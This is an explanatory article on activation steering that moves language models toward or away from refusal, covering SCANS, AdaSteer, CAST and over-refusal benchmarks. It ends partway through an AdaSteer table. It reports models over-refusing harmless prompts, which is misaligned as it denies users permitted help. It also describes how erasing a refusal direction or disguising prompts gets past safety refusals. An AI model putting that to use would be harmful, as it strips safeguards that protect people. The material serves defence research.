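# Steering language models both toward and away from refusal with probes on their hidden states

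## How steering can raise or lower a model's tendency to refuse

Activation steering changes a large language model's behaviour by altering its internal numbers as it runs, without retraining. Several research groups have built safety defences on it. These defences use the model's internal numbers to classify a user's prompt as harmful or harmless, then shift the numbers to make a refusal more or less likely. Bidirectional steering makes the model more likely to refuse prompts classified as harmful and less likely to refuse those classified as harmless.

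Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but the trained models still make two kinds of error. The first is answering a harmful request. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested an early Mistral chat model on 200 plainly unsafe questions, with no safety instructions. The model complied fully with 64% of them, and its answers included recipes for illegal drugs. A jailbreak is a prompt written to cause this error in a model that would normally refuse. The opposite error is over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request, often because it contains an alarming word. In an example from *SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao), a user asked how to kill the lights in a room. Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 apologised and replied that it could not explain how to harm any living thing, "including lights in a room".

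Models that refuse more toxic prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models in *OR-Bench* and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two refusal rates.

### Hidden states and the refusal direction

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the previous layer's output. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers, which make it a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Researchers often use the hidden state of the prompt's last token, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, found that harmful and harmless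 prompts differ most clearly at that position.

A probe is any simple rule for reading a property of the prompt from hidden states. It can be a trained linear classifier, a projection onto a line, or a similarity score with a threshold. A steering vector is a list of numbers, the same length as the hidden state, that the software adds to it or subtracts from it.

The usual recipe for a steering vector is the difference in means. The experimenter runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the hidden state at a chosen layer for each, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

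v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The sets can be small. Cao and colleagues used 64 prompts of each kind.

The idea that a single direction controls refusal goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). Using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, they found one such direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they erased it from the hidden states, the model stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga. These changes in behaviour showed that the direction influences refusal and is not just correlated with it.

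*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises a 2025 result by Wollschläger and colleagues that whole families of directions control refusal and together form cones in the space of hidden states. This does not rule out the method as a defence, which needs only one direction that works, but it means that experimenters partly choose which direction to call "the" refusal direction.

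The subtraction also mixes whatever marks a prompt as harmful with whatever makes the model refuse, because a safety-trained model refuses most of the harmful set and answers most of the harmless set.

### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, which average (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference in means is then v = (2, 0). Suppose also that the model refuses any prompt whose first number exceeds 2, the midpoint between the averages.

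The question about killing the lights sits at (2.4, 0.8), because the word "kill" moves it to the right, and the model refuses it. Subtracting half of v moves it to (1.4, 0.8), and the model answers. Adding half of v moves it to (3.4, 0.8), further into the range where the model refuses. The second number, which might represent the topic or language of the prompt, stays at 0.8 either way. Real models respond less predictably. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) notes that a push that is too strong can make the output incoherent, and one that is too weak may do nothing.

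A jailbreak prompt might sit at (1.6, 1.3). Its disguise has moved it left of the line, so the model answers. Adding half of v moves it to (2.6, 1.3), and the model refuses. Shen and colleagues saw a similar arrangement in real hidden states from the deeper layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with jailbreak prompts lying between the harmful and harmless groups.

The example also shows why it is hard to choose which way to push. A probe that reads only the first number would classify the lights question, at 2.4, as harmful and the jailbreak, at 1.6, as harmless. A bidirectional system would then push the lights question to 3.4 and the jailbreak to 0.6, making both errors worse. To correct the model's mistakes, the probe has to detect something other than the model's own tendency to refuse. Cao and colleagues saw this problem in practice, finding that the last hidden state of a wrongly refused prompt can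 be indistinguishable from that of an unsafe one.

### Three policies for the push

One rule covers the main designs:

h′ = h + s(x) · α · v

Here h is the original hidden state, h′ the altered one, v the refusal direction, and α > 0 the steering strength. The factor s(x) depends on the prompt x, and its permitted values define the policy.

If s is always +1, the software steers every prompt toward refusal. Jailbreak Antidote, Shen and colleagues' method, works this way, except that it alters only about 5% of the numbers in the hidden state. Raising α increased the defence success rate, which is the share of jailbreak prompts that the model refuses or answers safely. Raising α also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary prompts. A negative α made the model less safe than it was with no defence.

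If s can only be 0 or +1, the policy is one-way gated steering, which pushes the model toward refusal when a probe fires and otherwise leaves it alone. Lee and colleagues introduced CAST, a system of this kind that measures how closely the hidden state aligns with a "condition vector" for harmful prompts and adds the refusal vector only when the similarity crosses a threshold. In their example, a small model under constant steering refused to name two countries that use the euro. With the gate, it answered, but incorrectly listed the European Union as the first country.

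A steering policy is bidirectional if s can be either −1 or +1, so that it can push the model toward or away from refusal. SCANS uses one similarity score to choose the direction. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach but also varies the strength of the push, using two readings of the model's hidden states.

| Prompt and verdict | Every prompt steered (s = +1) | One-way gated (s = 0 or +1) | Bidirectional (s = −1 or +1) |
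|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, correctly judged harmful | Push toward refusal | Push toward refusal | Push toward refusal |
| Harmful, wrongly judged harmless | Push toward refusal (the verdict plays no part) | No push; the model's own behaviour stands | Push away from refusal; the model may answer what it would have refused |
| Harmless, correctly judged harmless | Push toward refusal; new over-refusals are likely | No push; any existing over-refusal remains | Push away from refusal; an existing over-refusal may disappear |
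| Harmless, wrongly judged harmful | Push toward refusal | Push toward refusal | Push toward refusal |

Only the bidirectional policy can correct over-refusal that the model already had. It is also the only policy that can make the model more likely to answer a harmful prompt than it would be with no defence. A wrong verdict also has a larger effect under this policy. Right and wrong verdicts move the prompt's hidden state to points that are α‖v‖ apart with a gate and 2α‖v‖ apart with bidirectional steering, where ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector. In the worked example, these distances are one unit and two units.

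Gates sometimes misfire. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that CAST scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems with every model tested. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gate classed most of the maths questions as harmful, so the model refused them. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports the opposite problem when CAST was used to reduce toxic text. CAST's on/off trigger often failed to apply the steering, and toxicity fell little, especially with the small model Gemma 2 2B.

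Zhao and colleagues compared constant steering (Jailbreak Antidote) with gated steering (CAST) on seven kinds of jailbreak, and also measured the compliance rate, the share of harmless prompts that the model answers in full. Without any defence, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B had a defence success rate of 41.43% and a compliance rate of 95.00%. Jailbreak Antidote raised defence success to 69.57% but lowered compliance to 92.15%. CAST left compliance almost unchanged at 95.60%, but its defence success rate was only 42.00%, presumably because the gate seldom opened for disguised prompts. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, CAST raised defence success from 30.29% to 34.14% and lowered compliance from 86.25% to 81.95%.

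### The tests

XSTest is the oldest of the common over-refusal tests. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions by hand, 25 in each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, video games, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. They then edited these into 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) has a counterpart about killing a person. Llama 2 with its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, the figures were 14% and 15.6%. Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model was too sensitive to particular words. In 2024, Cui and colleagues judged XSTest too simple for the best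 new models, since Llama 3 70B handled nearly all 250 questions properly.

OKTest has 300 safe questions that contain harmful words. To build it, Shi, Wang and colleagues (*Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, 2024) collected more than a thousand sensitive words, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write harmless questions around them, and checked the results by hand. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 45.7% of the questions, and Vicuna 7B, a chat model derived from Llama, refused 14.3%.

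OR-Bench is far larger, with 80,000 supposedly harmless prompts, a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything. Cui and colleagues generated it automatically. A lightly restricted model, Mixtral 8x7B, wrote toxic prompts and rewrote each into five versions meant to sound alarming but be harmless. Cui and colleagues kept the versions that a majority of three other models judged safe. The hard subset contains the prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused.

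A model that scores well on one of these tests may not score well on another. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, found several that over-refuse much more on XSTest than on OR-Bench.

The simplest safety test is AdvBench, a list of 520 undisguised harmful requests. Llama 2 7B refused every AdvBench request that Cao and colleagues gave it before any steering, so on that model the test can detect damage done by a defence but no benefit. Jailbreak suites are harder because they disguise the harmful request. The seven attacks that Zhao and colleagues used include role-play, automatically optimised text, ciphers and less common languages. Shen and colleagues combined ten kinds of attack with 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, another common source. JailbreakBench also has a harmless half in the same format, which *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses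 to measure over-refusal.

### How researchers count refusals

Phrase matching, which takes little compute, marks a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock expression such as "I cannot" or "as an AI". The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that reads the reply and classifies it. Röttger and colleagues labelled every XSTest reply by hand and then tried both methods. For Llama 2 with its system prompt, the hand labels gave 59.6% full or partial refusals on the safe questions, phrase matching gave 48.4%, and GPT-4 as judge gave 36%. All three methods ranked the models in the same order. Phrase matching did misclassify individual replies, such as a helpful one about disposing of a dead hamster, which it counted as a refusal because it began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster".

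Partial refusals cause part of the disagreement, and because of them the refusal and compliance rates need not add up to 100%. In the same Llama 2 run, the model fully refused 38% of the safe questions and fully answered 40.4%. Figures from different papers can therefore be hard to compare even when the model and the test are the same. Cao and colleagues, who counted refusals by matching phrases, recorded a refusal rate of 53.67% for Llama 2 7B on OKTest, eight points above Shi and colleagues' published figure. Counting methods or model settings could explain the gap.

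The error rate of phrase matching depends on the model. Cui and colleagues found that it differed from GPT-4's verdicts by only 2.4% on one model and 1.2% on another. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a harsher check on three models, which sampled only replies whose label disagreed with that of most other models. For one of the three, the small OLMoE-1B-7B, most of the refusal labels on these items were wrong. Such a sample concentrates the difficult cases, so it is a poor guide to the average error. These cases still matter for steering, because a defence is built to change exactly the borderline replies. Steering can also cause errors itself. If a strong push garbles the output, the text contains no apology, so phrase matching records it as an answer.

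A reply without a stock refusal may still contain nothing harmful, so Arditi and colleagues reported both a refusal score based on stock phrases and a safety score from a judge model. Judge models can also disagree with each other. When *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* ran two judges on the same replies, they agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.990) but much less on whether a model had complied with a harmful request (0.356). One judge put Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%.

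### Disputed labels

Even a perfect count of refusals would not settle which prompts a model should refuse. *LLM-VA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method that ties a model's willingness to answer to its judgement of harm, notes that nearly half of OR-Bench can be regarded as harmful by other criteria. It cites *ORFuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from largely the same group, in which 20 volunteers judged whether each prompt in a random sample was toxic. By majority vote, they classed about 51% of the sampled OR-Bench prompts as harmful.

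The sample was a tenth of the hard subset, so the figure does not describe the full 80,000 prompts. The volunteers also agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.552, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and about a third of the OR-Bench prompts got a toxicity rating between 0.4 and 0.6. They split evenly on a question about making a convincing replica of a university degree as a prop. They largely agreed on others, such as a question about expressing controversial opinions online "while avoiding detection", which they rated 0.975 out of 1 although OR-Bench lists it as harmless. The ratings fit XSTest's safe questions better, averaging 0.17 against 0.53 for the OR-Bench sample.

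Cui and colleagues estimated that only 1.8% of their prompts were toxic, assuming that one prompt in ten was toxic before the vote and that the three-model panel let 16% of those through. Selection probably explains part of the gap between 1.8% and 51%. Strong models would keep refusing any toxic prompts that got past the panel, and prompts enter the hard subset by being refused repeatedly. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) plotted the hidden states of both sets for Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and its results fit this explanation: the 80,000 prompts were close to the harmless group, and the hard subset was closer to the harmful one. The choice of judge also matters. Cui and colleagues tried human workers but preferred the panel of models, saying that people often lacked the specialist knowledge to tell whether a prompt was dangerous.

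The dispute matters for bidirectional steering. If ordinary readers would consider half of a "harmless" set harmful, a defence that steers the model away from refusing those prompts will score well for answers that another test would count as failures. The labels can also affect how a defence is built. AdaSteer takes the harmless examples for its harmfulness direction from OR-Bench, and uses wrongly refused OR-Bench prompts to set how strongly it steers the model toward answering.

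## SCANS: one similarity score decides which way to push

SCANS (Safety-Conscious Activation Steering) is a 2024 system that steers models both toward and away from refusal. Cao and colleagues built it mainly to reduce over-refusal. They worked with Llama 2 and Vicuna, which already refused almost every undisguised harmful request, so there was more room to improve on harmless prompts. Their published results cover models from 2023 and 2024. A 2026 retest compared SCANS with methods that only push toward refusal.

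Developers could retrain a model to reduce over-refusal, but examples of wrongly refused prompts were scarce at the time. Other methods adjust the probability of each token as the model generates it, which slows generation. SCANS needs one round of preparation per model. It then runs each prompt through the model once with an extra word attached, classifies the prompt as harmful or harmless, and steers the reply accordingly.

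### Building the refusal vectors

Cao and colleagues start with 64 harmful requests, chosen at random from AdvBench, and 64 harmless questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They call these prompts the anchor data. They run the model on all 128 prompts and record the hidden state of the last token at every layer. The difference between the two sets' mean hidden states at each layer is that layer's refusal vector. Because AdvBench consists of commands and TruthfulQA of questions, the vectors may also contain some of the difference between a command and a question.

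Steering every layer at once could disrupt the output too much, so Cao and colleagues looked for the layers that matter most for refusal. They divided the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B into early, middle and late groups, and found the main axis (the first principal component) of the refusal vectors in each group. They multiplied that axis by the matrix the model uses after its last layer to turn a hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that a push along the axis would favour. For the middle group, layers 10 to 20, the top ten included "rejected", "impossible", "reject" and "cannot", as well as fragments such as "zas" and "ball". The top tokens for the early and late groups had no visible connection with refusal.

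Ten tokens from one model are weak evidence, but Cao and colleagues also steered each group of layers separately and measured the effects. Steering the early layers severely damaged the model's ability to write. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose from 7.76 to 2,946, and some replies were strings of question marks and brackets. Steering the late layers raised perplexity less than steering the middle layers (to 8.15 against 9.32), but it also reduced over-refusal less. The model still refused 7.00% of the OKTest questions after late-layer steering, compared with 0.33% after middle-layer steering. The two differed less on XSTest, where middle-layer steering led to fewer refusals of safe questions (9.2% against 12.0%) but also slightly fewer refusals of unsafe ones (93.5% against 95.0%).

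The settings for each model are in an extended version of the paper, *Nothing in Excess* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024). SCANS steers layers 10 to 20 in models with 7 billion parameters and layers 16 to 26 in models with 13 billion.

### Why the prompt's last hidden state is a poor signal

The software now has a vector and must determine whether to add or subtract it. The prompt's last hidden state is an unreliable guide because it already reflects whether the model is about to refuse. A probe that reads this state would repeat the model's mistake, as the lights question showed.

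A better probe needs a signal of harm that is separate from the coming refusal, and there is evidence that models have one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that pushing hidden states along the refusal direction tends to make the model refuse without reversing its judgement of whether the prompt is harmful.

Cao and colleagues' solution is to attach a positive reply such as "Sure" to the end of the prompt, as if the model had already started to agree. They run the model on the combined text and record two hidden states at each layer. The first, a_p, belongs to the last token of the prompt, and the second, a_e, to the last token of the whole text. The difference between them is the hidden-state transition:

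a_t = a_p − a_e

The extra word cannot alter a_p, because these models read from left to right. It affects only a_e. After a harmless prompt, "Sure" leads into an ordinary helpful answer, so a_e should reflect helpful behaviour even if the model had been about to refuse. After a harmful prompt, "Sure" leads into a harmful answer, and a_e should reflect that instead. The transition should therefore point in different directions for the two kinds of prompt. (Cao and colleagues describe it as a change from a_p to a_e, although their formula subtracts in the opposite order. The sign makes no difference, because they compute every transition the same way.)

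To check this, the paper plots the transitions for the XSTest prompts at three layers of Llama 2 7B. The safe and unsafe prompts form separate clusters in the middle and late layers, which supports using the transition as a signal. The plots do not show how much the added "Sure" contributes. The paper's ablation tests vary the layers, the steering strength and the threshold one at a time, but they do not test this step.

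### From the similarity score to the push

To get a reference for comparing new prompts, Cao and colleagues attach "Sure" to each of the same 64 harmful anchors and average their transitions at every layer. They call the result the harm direction, d_l. They compute no such direction from the harmless anchors, so the probe measures only how closely a prompt resembles known harmful requests.

For a new prompt q, the software computes the transition at each layer and its cosine similarity to the harm direction, then averages over a set of layers L:

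s(q) = (1/|L|) · Σ cos(a_t,l(q), d_l)

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The set L covers layers 10 to 31 in the 7B models and layers 16 to 26 in the 13B models.

A threshold T turns the score into a sign, and the sign sets the push:

σ(q) = −1 if s(q) < T, and +1 otherwise

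Here σ(q) takes the place of s(x) in the general steering rule. Cao and colleagues set T to about 0.75 for the 7B models and between 0.6 and 0.75 for the 13B models. The steering strength α is 3.5 for both Llama 2 models. The score affects only the direction of the push, which depends on whether the score is above or below T. With T at 0.75, prompts that score 0.74 and 0.76 get pushes of equal size in opposite directions, as do prompts that score 0.3 and 0.99.

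Even harmless prompts score well above zero, presumably because adding "Sure" changes the hidden state in much the same way whatever comes before it. The threshold of 0.75 therefore has to separate high scores from slightly higher ones, even though the scale starts at −1.

### Two prompts worked through

We can illustrate the whole sequence with the earlier two-number model, which has a single layer. All the numbers are invented. The refusal vector is still v = (2, 0), and the model refuses any prompt whose first number exceeds 2. We set α = 0.5, T = 0.75, and the harm direction d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

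The harmless prompt, the question about killing the lights, has the last hidden state a_p = (2.4, 0.8), so the unsteered model refuses. With "Sure" attached, the final state is a_e = (1.4, 0.8). The transition a_p − a_e = (1.0, 0) also has length 1, so its cosine similarity to d is 1.0 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.60. This is below 0.75, so σ = −1. The software subtracts half of v, which moves the prompt's state to (1.4, 0.8), and the model answers.

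The harmful prompt is a request for help breaking into a government database. Its a_p = (3.0, 1.2) and a_e = (2.2, 0.6), so the transition is (0.8, 0.6). The transition's similarity to d is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, which is above the threshold, so σ = +1. Steering moves the state to (4.0, 1.2), and the model refuses, as it would have without steering.

Both outcomes match the real system's behavior. Under SCANS, Llama 2 7B listed ways to turn off a light and still refused to explain how to hack a government database.

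Now suppose another harmful request sits at (2.8, 1.2) and scores 0.70. The unsteered model would refuse it, but SCANS classes it as harmless and moves it to (1.8, 1.2), which makes the model answer.

### Results on harmless and harmful requests

Cao and colleagues checked their phrase matching by hiring three people from outside the project to judge replies from Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B on XSTest and OKTest. The human counts came close to the automatic ones. Arditi and colleagues also scored replies for harmful content, but Cao and colleagues did not, so their figures measure only how often the model refused, not how dangerous its other answers were.

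The table gives refusal rates averaged over Llama 2 and Vicuna, each at 7 and 13 billion parameters. It includes two rival methods that Cao and colleagues ran on the same models. Self-CD, from Shi and colleagues, adjusts token probabilities to reduce over-refusal. DRO trains a safety prompt made of numbers instead of words.

| Test | No defence | Self-CD | DRO | SCANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe questions (lower is better) | 32.50% | 15.70% | 32.71% | 7.80% |
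| OKTest (lower is better) | 28.08% | 22.58% | 23.16% | 1.75% |
| TruthfulQA (lower is better) | 6.54% | 6.40% | 12.78% | 0.57% |
| XSTest, unsafe questions (higher is better) | 96.37% | 92.75% | 98.30% | 92.87% |
| AdvBench (higher is better) | 99.23% | 94.02% | 99.41% | 99.24% |
| Malicious (higher is better) | 92.25% | 83.75% | 99.39% | 98.25% |

SCANS removed about three quarters of the refusals on XSTest's safe questions and nearly all of those on OKTest. Self-CD refused almost the same share of the unsafe questions as SCANS, but twice as many of the safe ones. The AdvBench and TruthfulQA results deserve less weight because the anchor prompts came from the same two collections. Cao and colleagues left the anchor prompts out of the tests, but the remaining prompts closely resemble them.

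With steering, the refusal rate on unsafe questions fell from 96.37% to 92.87%, so the share that the models did not refuse almost doubled, from 3.63% to 7.13%. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to misclassified prompts. On Malicious, a set of 100 harmful questions, the refusal rate rose. Most of this gain came from Vicuna 7B, which refused 76% without steering and 98% with it. The push toward refusal can therefore improve safety when the original model is weak at refusing harmful questions.

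Cao and colleagues also varied Vicuna 7B's steering strength across prompt sets, using 3.5 on XSTest and OKTest, 2.5 on Malicious, and 1.5 on AdvBench and TruthfulQA. They used a strength of 4 throughout for Vicuna 13B. A deployed defence would lack the advantage this gave Vicuna 7B, because it has to apply one setting, or one rule for choosing the setting, to every prompt.

### The steered model follows the probe

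Cao and colleagues also tested three later or larger models. The next table puts the XSTest refusal rates of all seven side by side.

| Model | Safe questions, before → after | Unsafe questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0% → 9.2% | 100.0% → 93.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 34.4% → 7.2% | 99.5% → 97.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 20.8% → 5.6% | 88.0% → 87.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.8% → 9.2% | 98.0% → 93.5% |
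| Qwen1.5 32B | 18.8% → 14.4% | 99.0% → 98.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.6% → 4.0% | 90.0% → 95.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.2% → 10.4% | 80.0% → 91.1% |

Steering narrowed the range of refusal rates across the models from 13.6%–58.0% to 4.0%–14.4% on the safe questions, and from 80%–100% to 87%–98% on the unsafe ones. All four models that had refused at least 98% of the unsafe questions, including Vicuna 13B at exactly 98%, refused fewer of them after steering. Llama 3 and Gemma 2, which had started with lower refusal rates on the unsafe questions, refused more of those and fewer of the safe ones.

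This pattern makes sense if the push is strong enough to override what the model would otherwise do, so that the reply depends mostly on how the probe classes the question. The probe's measured accuracy fits that account. On XSTest with Llama 2 7B, its recall was 0.950, so it classed 190 of the 200 unsafe questions as harmful and missed 10. Its precision was 0.875, meaning that 87.5% of the questions it classed as harmful were unsafe, which implies that it wrongly classed about 27 of the 250 safe questions as harmful. The steered model made about as many errors of each kind as the probe, answering 13 unsafe questions and refusing 23 safe ones.

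Llama 2 7B gave those 13 unsafe answers but also answered 122 more safe questions. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how dangerous the 13 answers were, which refusal counts don't measure.

The similarity score compared well with dedicated tools as a classifier. On the same questions, GPT-4 had a precision of 0.878 and a recall of 0.970, while Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content, had 0.813 and 0.825. OpenAI's moderation service matched GPT-4's precision but detected only 43% of the unsafe questions.

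Precision also depends on how common harmful prompts are. In XSTest, 44% of prompts are unsafe, but suppose only 100 in 10,000 were harmful. If the probe still caught 95 of them and flagged 0.8% of the harmless ones (the rate at which the steered Llama 2 7B refused TruthfulQA questions), it would raise about 79 false alarms and its precision would be about 0.55. SCANS would then steer the model toward refusing those 79 prompts, most of which it would have answered without steering.

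SCANS did much worse on OR-Bench's hard subset than on XSTest. Llama 2 7B refused 91.13% of the subset without a defence and 60.20% with SCANS. This was still the best result of the methods compared, ahead of Self-CD at 72.18%, and the model refused all of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. If the replies again followed the probe, the probe classed roughly three fifths of the hard subset as harmful. Volunteers in the ORFuzz study classed about half of their sample from the subset as harmful, so many people may agree that some of the prompts the model still refused are harmful.

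### Moving the threshold

If the probe's classification largely determines the reply, the choice of T matters a great deal. A higher T makes the probe classify more prompts as harmless. Cao and colleagues varied T on Llama 2 7B and recorded the refusal rates.

| Threshold T | XSTest safe | OKTest | TruthfulQA | XSTest unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.13% | 71.0% |
| 0.75 | 9.2% | 0.33% | 0.80% | 93.5% |
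| 0.70 | 33.2% | 8.33% | 5.71% | 99.5% |
| 0.65 | 46.0% | 33.67% | 10.49% | 99.5% |
| 0.60 | 65.2% | 50.00% | 25.23% | 100.0% |
| No defence | 58.0% | 53.67% | 5.05% | 100.0% |

Lowering T from 0.75 to 0.70 makes the model refuse another 60 of the 250 safe XSTest questions and another 12 of the unsafe ones. Raising T from 0.75 to 0.80 makes it answer 14 more safe questions and 45 more unsafe ones. Between 0.70 and 0.80, the refusal rate changes by nearly 30 percentage points on both the safe and the unsafe questions. A large share of each group must therefore have scores within this narrow band, where the two groups overlap.

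Cao and colleagues chose T = 0.75 because it gave the best overall balance in this sweep. The sweep used the same test prompts as their main results, so the threshold was tuned to the test. This favors both the main results and the probe's precision and recall on XSTest. Because the trade-off is so steep, a small shift in scores, caused by a new model or a different style of prompt, could matter as much as a change in T.

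The two ends of the table show the two ways bidirectional steering can leave a model worse off than no defence. At T = 0.60, Llama 2 7B refused a quarter of the TruthfulQA questions, five times its normal rate, because the software was steering it toward refusal on ordinary questions. At T = 0.80, it answered 58 unsafe XSTest questions, all of which it would have refused without steering. A one-way gate with the same probe and threshold would have left those 58 refusals in place.

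The published sweep lists the refusal rate on Malicious at T = 0.80 as 0.94, which is probably a misprint for 94%. The rate is 98% or higher at all four lower thresholds, and the overall average printed for T = 0.80, 96.21%, is correct only if the entry is 94%.

The steering strength matters far less than the threshold. Between α = 1.5 and α = 4, the refusal rate on XSTest stayed between 9.2% and 10.8% for safe questions and between 91% and 94% for unsafe ones. But refusals on OKTest fell from 7.00% to 0.33% as α rose to 3, which suggests the weakest setting failed to overturn some of the model's refusals. Cao and colleagues recommend values from 2 to 4. At α = 10, the replies broke down in both directions. The model repeated "I am not able" after a harmful prompt and "common" after a harmless question about a word's meaning.

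### The cost to general ability

SCANS always steers the model, because σ is never zero. A question about algebra or philosophy gets a full push toward or away from refusal, even though the unsteered model would have answered it. Cao and colleagues measured the effect with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

Llama 2 7B's score fell 6.7 points, from 47.2% to 40.5%, and Vicuna 7B's fell 3.1 points. The paper describes the loss in 7B models as "within 5%". Llama 2 7B's drop is larger than that, but the phrase may refer to the average of the two drops, which is 4.9 points. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, which means Llama 2 7B lost around 30% of its margin over guessing. The larger models lost much less, with drops of 0.6 points for Llama 2 13B and 0.8 for Vicuna 13B.

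Steering also made the 7B models worse at predicting ordinary text. Vicuna 7B's perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 7.34 to 11.53, while neither 13B model's rose by more than one point. Scores for summarising news articles fell slightly for all four models. These tests do not show whether the damage came from prompts the probe judged harmless or from ordinary prompts it judged harmful. The second cause is plausible because AlphaSteer found that CAST's gate classed most maths questions as harmful, but a strong push away from refusal could also make an answer worse.

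SCANS slowed Llama 2 7B slightly, from 40.60 to 39.62 tokens per second, and increased its memory use by about 1%.

### Direct requests, but no jailbreaks

None of the safety tests in the paper includes a jailbreak attack. AdvBench and Malicious both come from papers about attacks on language models, but Cao and colleagues used only the plain harmful requests. The unsafe half of XSTest, the harmful instructions in RepE-Data (another mixed set), and OR-Bench's toxic prompts are also undisguised. The refusal rates above 90% therefore show that SCANS mostly preserves a model's ability to refuse openly harmful requests.

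Tests with direct requests are a poor guide to how SCANS would handle disguised ones. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation of 16 models by Sun and colleagues, in which the models that over-refused more also resisted jailbreaks better. A method that reduces over-refusal might therefore weaken that resistance, which direct requests would not reveal.

The probe's design might also lead the model to answer a jailbreak that it would have refused without SCANS. The probe's harm direction is an average over 64 openly harmful requests, and it classifies a prompt as harmful only if adding "Sure" changes the hidden state in a similar way. If a disguise altered this change enough to bring the score below 0.75, the software would push the prompt away from refusal.

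## AdaSteer: two readings set the size of the push

SCANS uses its similarity score only to choose the direction of the push, and Cao and colleagues never tested it on jailbreaks. AdaSteer (2025) defends against jailbreaks and also sets the size of the push for each prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested it against seven kinds of attack on three chat models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

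AdaSteer argues that no fixed steering strength suits every prompt. A jailbreak whose hidden state lies far from the region where the model refuses needs a strong push, but a push that strong also makes the model refuse harmless prompts. The method therefore measures how close the model is to refusing each prompt and how harmful the prompt appears. It uses these two readings to calculate the strengths of two pushes, one toward refusal and one toward answering.

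### Two directions from three groups of prompts

The usual difference in means mixes harm with refusal. Zhao and colleagues reduce this mixing by separating the harmful prompts that the model refused from those that it answered:

d_RD = mean(harmful, refused) − mean(harmful, answered)

d_HD = mean(harmless, answered) − mean(harmful, answered)

The refusal direction, d_RD, which AdaSteer calls the "rejection direction", comes from comparing two groups of harmful prompts, so whatever marks a prompt as harmful should largely cancel out. The harmfulness direction, d_HD, comes from comparing two groups of prompts that the model answered, so refusal should largely cancel out. Despite its name, d_HD points from harmful prompts toward harmless ones.

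The groups are very small. Zhao and colleagues used 15 answered harmful prompts for Llama 3.1, 13 for Qwen2.5 and 5 for Gemma 2, with equal numbers of refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. They took the harmful prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and two similar collections. They were surprised that so few were enough, but an average over five prompts could still reflect their topics as well as their harmfulness.

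AdaSteer then measures how far a new prompt's hidden state h lies along each direction. *PatchBench*, a study of side effects by Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), includes an independent rebuild of AdaSteer and gives these formulas:

pos_RD = (h − m) · d_RD

pos_HD = (h − m) · d_HD

Here m is the mean hidden state of the harmful prompts the model answered, and the dot is the dot product. A higher pos_RD means the prompt is closer to refusal, and a higher pos_HD should mean the prompt looks more harmless. AdaSteer takes the two readings at different layers, 8 and 13 in Llama 3.1.

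### Where harmless prompts and jailbreaks overlap

Zhao and colleagues published average readings for each set of prompts. The jailbreak averages cover only the attacks that the unsteered model answered. AlpacaEval is a set of ordinary instructions. The last two columns give the strengths of the pushes toward refusal (λ_r) and toward answering (λ_c).

| Prompts given to Llama 3.1 8B | pos_RD | pos_HD | λ_r | λ_c |
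|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: automatically written (AutoDAN) | −74.84 | −17.36 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Jailbreak: ciphers | −72.16 | −12.78 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
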